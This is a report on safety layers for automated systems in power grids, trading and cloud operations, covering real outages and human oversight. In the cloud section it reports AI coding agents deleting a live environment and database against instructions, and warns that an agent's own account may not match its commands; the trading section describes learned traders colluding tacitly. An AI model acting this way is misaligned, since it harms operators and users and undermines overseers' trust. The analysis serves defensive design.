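Writing a barrier function for a large grid is difficult, so some researchers train a neural network to serve as one. Albustami and colleagues note that the validity of such barriers has been tested experimentally rather than proved. The safety layer is then also a learned component, and it needs the same scrutiny as the controller it is meant to restrain.

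### NERC's position and newer guidance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. Its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations offers non-binding advice. It treats AI as support for system operators, who remain responsible for decisions. NERC also certifies those operators, and Choi's list of unsettled questions includes how an AI would fit into that certification.

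The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is newer, and it is stricter about language models, which it says should almost certainly not make safety decisions. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) presents the guidance as a way for power plants to adopt AI without weakening safety or cybersecurity. The guidance is not binding either. For now, no dedicated American standard exists for certifying a learned controller with authority over a grid, so a utility that wants to use one would have to justify it under the general reliability rules.

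In a February 2026 post on Energy Central, a commentator argued that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main grid, because nobody can definitively audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. This is a good reason not to give such an agent unrestricted access, but a weaker objection to an agent that can only propose actions to a verified filter, since auditors can then concentrate on the filter. The filter would have to cover voltage, line loads and relay trips as well as frequency, and no published filter yet covers them all for a full-sized grid.

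NERC's most urgent warning about AI in 2026 was a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, issued in May about data centres and other large computing loads on the grid. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that some of these loads had disconnected without warning, and that in certain events more than 1,000 MW dropped off within seconds. NERC (2026) says that planning studies had not predicted these losses.

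Losing demand has the opposite effect to losing a power station. In the 25 GW example, a sudden loss of 1 GW of demand would make the frequency rise by 0.33 Hz a second, and the lighter load on the lines would also tend to raise the voltage. Grid operators therefore need to know the settings at which data centres disconnect, as they do for solar plants, and to test what happens if many disconnect in response to the same disturbance.

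## Financial markets: trading limits, halts and kill switches

A financial market, unlike a power grid, can stop for a few minutes and restart without much harm, so its safeguards mostly block orders or halt trading. Thousands of firms each run their own algorithms, and no controller directs them all. Most of these algorithms are fixed rules or optimisers, although some firms use learned models.

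### How a market coordinates its traders

Whether an order to buy or sell shares is safe depends on what other traders do. An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called an order book. Suppose buyers are offering to buy 300 shares at $100, 500 at $99.90 and 1,000 at $95. If someone sells 1,000 shares without setting a minimum price, the last 200 sell for $95. If the buyer at $99.90 cancels just before the sale, 700 shares sell for $95.

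The exchange's program matches buy and sell orders by a fixed rule, usually best price first and then earliest order. Each firm decides what to buy or sell. Other algorithms trade between markets to keep related prices in line, so a fall in one market soon reaches the others.

Japan's Financial Services Agency reports in *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) that registered high-speed traders accounted for 32% to 37% of share trading by value in Tokyo between January 2024 and June 2025, and sent about 75% of all orders. They sent about 99% of new orders in futures and options on the Osaka exchange. Only 55 firms were registered as high-speed traders.

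These figures understate the role of algorithms, because slower investors use them too. Algorithms handled about 54% of share trading by value on India's National Stock Exchange by the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, considers professional trading without algorithms an exception (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

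### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their findings. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

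| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, begin to sell; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
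| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover |

The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule usually slows selling when few people are trading. But high-frequency traders, who hold very little for long, were now passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the algorithm sells 900. If high-frequency traders then trade those contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, although no new investor has arrived to buy them.

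By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, more than ten times what the high-frequency traders had been willing to hold. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same way as on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. But trading that had been harmless on those days gave the market little support when one seller had so many contracts to sell.

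The five-second pause stopped the loop. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, says the pause gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. Buyers returned and prices rose.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved too far, which removed buyers just as sell orders were arriving. Some orders then met "stub quotes", offers to buy at a cent or so that nobody expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from their earlier levels. The exchanges later cancelled them.

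The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini orders that day without intending to complete them. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Such orders could have made the imbalance worse, but they don't account for the whole crash.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about 10% of US share trading. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure back several years.

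Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that tracked when a Power Peg order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

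Knight had released the code in stages, but this could not reveal the problem, because orders with the flag arrived only when the programme began on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The company had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders because it did not detect that the original orders were complete. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

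In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

One internal account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit. If the final $6.65 billion had built up steadily, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, so staff had to spot the excess on a monitoring screen that did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

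### Failures of interaction and failures of one firm

Knight's software behaved in a way its designers never intended. A simple check could have caught this, for example by comparing the number of shares each customer ordered with the number the firm sent out. Such a check belongs in the firm's own safety layer, because nobody else knows what the customer ordered.

In the flash crash, most algorithms did what their designers intended, and the danger came from their reactions to one another. No firm could see all of these reactions. The fund could have stopped its own selling by setting a minimum price, but a safeguard for the whole market has to come from the exchanges.

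Neither level can replace the other. Knight was buying some shares and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so the market as a whole barely moved and an index-based halt would not have helped. Yet the harm spread beyond the firm. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

A firm can test for a missing counter on its own, but it cannot reproduce a feedback loop like the one in 2010 by replaying an ordinary day's prices, because those prices don't respond to its orders. EU rules require firms to show that their systems can handle twice their recent peak volume, but this tests only capacity. An assessor should also ask for simulations in which other traders respond to the firm's orders, including some who withdraw from the market.

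### The safeguards in the order they act

| Safeguard | What it does | US basis | EU basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order check | Rejects an order with an unreasonable price or size | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6, Article 15 |
| Firm limit | Blocks new orders when the firm's total exposure is too high | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6, Article 15 |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops new ones | Exchange rules and firms' own controls | RTS 6, Article 12 |
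| Price band | Prevents trades in one share too far from its recent price | Limit Up-Limit Down plan | MiFID II, Article 48, through each exchange |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all shares | Exchange rules | No single halt for the whole EU |

MiFID II is the EU's main law on securities trading, and RTS 6 contains its detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm.

Order checks act first. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only warn. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, but the trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The hard limits were far too loose to stop the remaining $189 billion,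 which went to a selling algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the original order, to stop an algorithm that is stuck in a loop. This check would have caught Knight's fault. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 already required controls against duplicate orders and excessive total exposure in 2012. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). A rule and a signed certificate are weak evidence by themselves that the controls work. The assessor should send a harmless oversized order through a test connection and confirm that the system rejects it.

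A kill switch can stop trading when the checks miss a fault, but it leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. It can also interrupt a trade halfway, such as after the firm has bought shares but before it has sold the futures that would offset the risk. At Knight's average rate of loss, waiting ten minutes to use the switch would cost about $100 million. Firms should decide in advance who may use the switch and what triggers it, and automate it where losses can build up within seconds.

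Price bands are the next safeguard if a fault spreads beyond one firm. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC chair told Congress, US exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10% in five minutes. The Limit Up-Limit Down plan later replaced these pauses. For most of the day, it keeps large companies' shares within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

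Market-wide halts are the last resort. They depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. If it closed at 6,000, the thresholds would be:

- 7%, at 5,580: a halt of 15 minutes
- 13%, at 5,220: another halt of 15 minutes
- 20%, at 4,800: no more trading that day

The first two thresholds do not apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the crash did not reach it. The S&P 500 fell about 8.6% at its worst, which would trigger a halt today.

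### What a halt costs and when it backfires

During a halt, investors cannot sell, and firms cannot adjust trades that protect them from further losses. A halt in one share can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in US shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares, so traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares were not trading. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

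The prospect of a halt can increase selling as investors rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, trading paused within 15 minutes of opening. After it resumed, the index's loss reached 7% in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening.

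The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, another 2% fall would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell immediately. The US thresholds are 6 and 7 percentage points apart. US markets halted after falling 7% on four days in March 2020 and did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later found no significant magnet effect on those days, although four days of the same crisis are a small sample.

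How long a trading halt should last depends on what must happen during it. In 2010, a five-second halt was long enough for algorithms to cancel orders and for some buyers to return, but too short for most people to work out what was happening. If the cause is alarming news or a faulty system, people need minutes.

### Learned traders that collude without communicating

The algorithms in both failures followed written rules. A learned trader adds a different concern, because it may discover that competing less is profitable.

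Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $50 is worth $51.20. Every 1,000 shares either of them buys raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and 40,000 | $50.80 | $16,000 |
| 30,000 and 30,000 | $50.60 | $18,000 |
| 45,000 and 30,000 | $50.75 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive result, in which neither trader can gain by changing alone. Both do better in the second row, but each could then gain by buying 45,000 shares instead. The second row can last only if something discourages cheating, such as the expectation that the other trader will respond by trading aggressively next time. Other investors lose in the second row because the price stays further from the share's true value.

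In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that simple programs can learn such punishments. They simulated two sellers of competing products, each using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for every action in every situation. The programs could choose among 15 prices and see the previous round's prices, but could not send messages. Over 1,000 runs, they gained on average about 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. In the share example, that would mean $17,700 each. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

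*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies collusion between trading algorithms. Its Q-learning traders knew an asset's value and traded alongside other investors and a market maker, which set the price. When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and to punish price movements that suggested another had cheated. When there was a lot, prices were too noisy to reveal cheating, but the algorithms still earned more than the competitive profit because each had got poor results by chance when trading aggressively and stopped trying it too soon. The researchers call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

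Critics have good reasons to doubt that real markets would behave this way. Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, and their share of the collusive profit fell to about 56% with four sellers. Real markets have many more traders, and new ones can enter when profits are high. The result also depends on the learning method, as Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*. Prices became much more competitive when programs also learned from the prices they had not chosen.

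Given these objections, collusion is less likely in busy markets than in thinly traded ones with a few similar firms. Firms can also train their algorithms in simulation, where 850,000 rounds may take only minutes. Investigators would find no messages between the algorithms, so a better test is to make one trained algorithm compete harder in simulation and see whether the others punish it.

### What regulators and central banks say about AI

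In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and sell together. The first concern is still largely theoretical, but an assessor can examine it by checking whether the model's simulated profits come mainly from disorderly periods and whether its own orders helped to cause them.

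In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. It also highlighted firms' dependence on a small number of suppliers. The International Monetary Fund has warned of volatility, collusion and the concentration of models in securities markets, according to Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets*.

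The EU's trading rules already cover much of what an AI agent might do. Under ESMA's reading, a firm is trading by algorithm if software sets the price, timing or size of an order, even if a person approves the order before it is sent. A language-model agent that sets any of these would therefore need the same order checks and kill switch as any other trading algorithm. If the agent only alerts a trader to an opportunity, and the trader decides on and places the order without an algorithm, the algorithmic trading rules do not apply.

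In a non-binding briefing, ESMA (2026) suggests that firms retest a model after retraining it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. For now, the strongest protection against a machine-learned trading model, as with Knight's router, is hard limits outside the model's control, which the firm has tested with orders that should be blocked.

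## Cloud services and networks: automated changes and AI agents

Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, and many other businesses stop working when these services fail. Fixed rules and optimisers do most of the coordination. Several of the largest recent outages began when this software accepted a bad change and spread it, with no safety layer to block it. AI agents have started to diagnose faults and change live systems, and they also need a safety layer that can block bad changes.

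### What the control plane does

The control plane is the software that controls which servers are in use, which addresses lead to them and which routes traffic takes. The data plane carries the traffic. If the control plane fails, the data plane can often continue for a while on the last instructions it received, but nobody can add servers or steer traffic away from broken ones.

People could not keep a large cloud service's address records up to date by hand. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a database service, DynamoDB, that maintains hundreds of thousands of records in each region in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. These records need frequent updates as servers fail or new ones become available. If 200,000 records each needed one change a day and each change took a person one minute, the work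 would fill more than 400 eight-hour shifts each day. People can still repair a few records by hand, as Amazon's engineers had to do in October 2025.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS uses two programs to update DynamoDB's records. The Planner monitors the servers and plans which of them should receive traffic, and the Enactor carries out the plans. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate zones, so updates continue if one copy fails.

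Late on 19 October, two of the copies in northern Virginia interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reached the database's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
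4. The second Enactor then deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that had just come into use. This emptied the address record.

Programs could no longer connect to the database. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could update, so engineers had to intervene. Running three copies protects against one breaking down, but not against a mistake in how they interact. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

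Engineers restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted nearly 12 more hours. The messaging service Signal was out for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

Much of the delay came from the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a temporary lease on each server and must check the server every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-establish all the expired leases, but its attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued them again.

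This example, with invented numbers, shows why it got stuck. Suppose 120,000 servers need a lease, the system handles 10,000 requests a minute, and a request expires after 5 minutes. The first 50,000 succeed. The other 70,000 expire and rejoin the queue as new requests. If the system does not discard expired requests, it spends the next 7 minutes on them, and by then the new ones have expired too. This cycle repeats, so no other server gets a lease. Clearing the queue and admitting 10,000 requests a minute would give the remaining servers their leases in 7 minutes.

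AWS's engineers did something similar at 4:14 a.m., when they limited incoming work and restarted some of the system's machines. They had already tried other remedies and had no established procedure for this. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

A backlog of network settings then left some new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks mistook healthy equipment for faulty equipment behind the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and repeatedly removed it from service and put it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy equipment to service. Servers that customers had started before the outage stayed healthy throughout.

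### Changes that spread worldwide within minutes

Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025 because of a fault in Service Control, a program that checks requests against customers' quotas and other policies. Google had released new code for the program region by region, according to its incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, so the early stages of the release could not reveal the fault, as with Knight Capital's release.

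That policy change arrived on 12 June with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10, according to BTW Media. Within 40 minutes they had deployed an existing "red button" to turn off the new checks, Cyber Security News reported. But the harm had begun before anyone could have approved or vetoed the change.

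Most regions recovered within two hours, but one large American region took longer because its database was overloaded. BestHub lists a random delay before each program restarts as the missing safeguard. For example, if 6,000 programs restart together and the database can serve 200 a second, most will have to wait and may try again. Delaying each restart by a random time of up to a minute reduces the load to about 100 programs a second.

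Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. It uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the characteristics the model considers, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the new version exceeded the software's limit of 200. This crashed the software that routes traffic and took down websites, although an error in the model's scoring did not cause the crash.

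Engineers were slow to find the cause. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so the network received a good file in some five-minute cycles and a bad one in others, and it kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence, so staff suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but Cloudflare took about three hours from those errors to restore a good file worldwide.

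### Which safeguards would have helped

Staged release introduces a change to a small part of a system first and extends it to more of the system only if nothing goes wrong. Automatic rollback restores the previous version when measurements get worse. The table shows how these and three other safeguards apply to the outages.

| Safeguard | AWS | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Little help, because the fault was already in the software | Yes, if applied to the policy data | Yes, if applied to the file |
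| Automatic rollback | Only if the system had kept a usable older plan | Yes, with restarts spread out | Yes |
| Limit on what one change may touch | Yes, by refusing to remove every address | Yes, by confining the policy to one region | Yes, by confining the file to a few machines |
| Running on the last good state | Yes, with the previous addresses | Yes, with the previous policy | Yes, with the previous file |
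| Independent recovery tools | Yes, for a faster repair | Some help; the red button already existed | Mostly for customers, who could not log in |

Google rolled out its code in stages, and Cloudflare did the same with its database change, but neither did so with the data that triggered the crash, which can be just as dangerous. Cloudflare has good reason to send its file out quickly because attackers keep changing their methods, but sending each file to 1% of machines first and waiting five minutes would delay it for the rest by only those five minutes. To detect a fault in that time, Cloudflare would have to compare those machines with the rest, because even if all of them failed, the network's overall error rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

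Limits on a single change are simple to write. For example, a fixed rule could block any plan that removes more than 20% of a service's addresses. A fire in a data centre might require a larger removal, so the rule should let a person authorise one. After the outage, AWS promised a similar limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Keeping the last good state would have helped in all three cases. The alternatives are not always safe. Some of Cloudflare's machines ran older software that kept working with the bad file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so some customers' rules blocked real people. But the last good state becomes less reliable over time, as old addresses lead to servers that no longer exist, so operators need to know how many hours it remains usable.

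Recovery tools can fail along with the service they are meant to repair. AWS had to fix some of its internal tools before it could continue with the main repair. Its customers could not open support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but it locked customers out after an account system gave it invalid information. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that was also down. The best way to find such dependencies is to disconnect the main service in an exercise and try to restore it.

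Customers usually cannot inspect a cloud company's control plane, so they depend on what it publishes. AWS commits to publish a report after any broad outage in which a significant share of control-plane requests fail, and to keep it available for at least five years. A hospital or bank can use these reports to check whether its backup relies on the same services.

### The outages of November 2026

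In November 2026, Microsoft, US air traffic control and several other large organisations had outages within a week. None of the published explanations cites an AI agent as a cause.

Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email system. These servers stopped responding when planned maintenance coincided with extra traffic from Teams and the North American peak. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which generally puts more load on the servers that still work. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the defect dated from a July update and the outage reached 74 countries. A staged release in July would probably have missed a fault that appeared only under this combination of conditions. Testing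 under the heaviest expected load with some servers removed would have been more likely to find it.

The next day, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours after radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of its 22 high-altitude control centres. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that about 12,462 flights were cancelled, though not all as a direct result. The ground stop was the fallback state, which kept more aircraft from entering airspace that controllers could not reliably manage.

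The trouble began when a technician from L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that an attempt in October had failed, and that the technician "forced it through" on 13 November without knowing that the fibre line was faulty (JC Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026)). The router flooded the network with messages. Early FAA findings also pointed to equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

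Those involved disagree about the underlying cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked an unnamed manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new router, says the device worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked it for an update. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a wrong configuration and inadequate monitoring by L3Harris but admitted that the FAA's oversight had fallen short, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate, and L3Harris says it will cooperate.

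Whoever is right, a limit on how many messages one site could send into the network would probably have contained the flood. Technicians had installed these routers at least 68 times without trouble, but that record gave the FAA little assurance, because by the 3/*n* rule 68 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in 23. The failed attempt in October was a more useful warning.

JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages between 16 and 17 November. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers, and the companies said they had no evidence of either (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft ruled out "AI / agents" as the cause of its outage. An unnamed source said an attack had breached an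 unclassified CIA system, but nobody has connected it to the outages.

AI may still have contributed indirectly to one of them. It had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" after this patching. Patching quickly conflicts with staged release. If attackers can exploit a flaw two days after its publication, a seven-day release leaves the last machines exposed for five days. Operators can reduce this conflict by practising releases that take hours and by blocking access to vulnerable functions in the meantime.

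### How far AI agents run live systems

An operations agent reads alarms, logs and recent changes, looks for the cause of a fault, and proposes or makes a repair. When AWS introduced its DevOps Agent in December 2025, it said the agent had handled thousands of incidents inside Amazon and found the cause in an estimated 86% of them. At launch, people made the repairs.

At that rate, about one incident in seven does not get a correct diagnosis. An agent that reports it has no diagnosis does little harm, but one that acts on a plausible wrong diagnosis could make the outage worse. People also misdiagnose faults, as Cloudflare's staff did, so a fair test would give engineers and the agent the same past incidents and count harmful repairs separately from missed causes.

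The surveys of data centres and phone networks showed that operators are more cautious about letting AI make changes, but those surveys cover trust and staffing. The share of an agent's live changes that engineers later had to reverse would be better evidence of safety.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon instead blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected only a cost-reporting service in one region.

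The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can make a bad choice and loose permissions can let it carry that choice out. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the harm, but an operator also needs to know how often an agent attempts a deletion that a competent engineer would not.

### Permissions, approvals and logs

Engineers can list the commands that a system will accept from an agent, even though nobody can predict everything the agent might try. Railway interlockings are based on the same reasoning, so their designers don't need to predict which requests an interlocking will receive.

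Permissions have to be enforced outside the agent, because a written instruction only influences what the agent tries to do. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. It could not have done so using an account without permission to delete the database. Replit called the deletion unacceptable and began separating test databases from live ones.

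Tests cannot replace such a barrier. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a destructive command, the 3/*n* rule excludes only rates above about one in 333 tasks. An agent that carries out 600 tasks a day could still issue an average of nearly two destructive commands a day.

Commands that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. An agent with permission to restart one server might restart every server in turn, so the permission needs a limit on what share of a service's servers can be out of use at once, such as 5%. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions.

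Approval thresholds determine which commands go to a person. They should depend on how many customers a command could affect and whether anyone can undo it. The agent's confidence is a poor basis because the agent may be confident and wrong. If an agent proposes 600 changes in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer who must approve all of them has 48 seconds for each. If only 3% exceed the threshold, the reviewer has 18 to check and almost 27 minutes for each.

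An approval can go out of date, as the first Enactor's check did. If an engineer approves removing a faulty server and its backup fails a minute later, the removal is no longer safe. The system should therefore apply the approval only to the exact command the engineer saw, give the approval an expiry time, and check the conditions again just before acting.

The agent may also be unavailable when operators need it most. ThousandEyes reported that Cloudflare's outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that relied on their models to repair its systems could have lost its website and its repair agent at the same time. Engineers need a way to make essential repairs without the agent, and they need to practice that method regularly.

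Logs let investigators find out which control failed after a bad command, though they cannot prevent one. A useful log records the data the agent read, the model version, each command, the permission that allowed it, any approval and the result. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The agent's explanation of what it did is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account that does not match the commands it issued.

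## Human oversight when there is little time to act

An approval step or a veto relies on a person to notice a bad command and stop it in time. This human oversight needs a specification and a test before it is used, just as a relay or a runtime filter does.

### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The hardest of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but automation has taken away the practice that builds that skill.

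An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, but one who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. The operator may then struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the corrections were wrong. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing, and in manual plants some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that knowledge.

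Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect these events, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people, no one can check those decisions in real time, and a supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable.

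Bainbridge concluded that failures developing within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, and that the plant should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety engineers too often treat human variability as a liability, even though procedures and automation work only because people adapt them. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but Bainbridge's point about practice still holds, because operators can hardly improvise well in a plant they no longer know.

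### Measurements of takeover, reliance and skill

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only the average time, roughly 5 seconds, would give the slowest drivers too little time. Drivers can also take the wheel before they are fully in control of the car. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over.

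People who have time to think may still follow bad advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. As an AI improves and its errors become rarer, a human reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of them.

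Evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

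The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the centres became busier, which may account for some of the drop. The result suggests that skill can fade within months, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

Some skills last longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots mostly flew well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. Drills should therefore cover diagnosis as well as manual control.

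### The Patriot shootings of 2003

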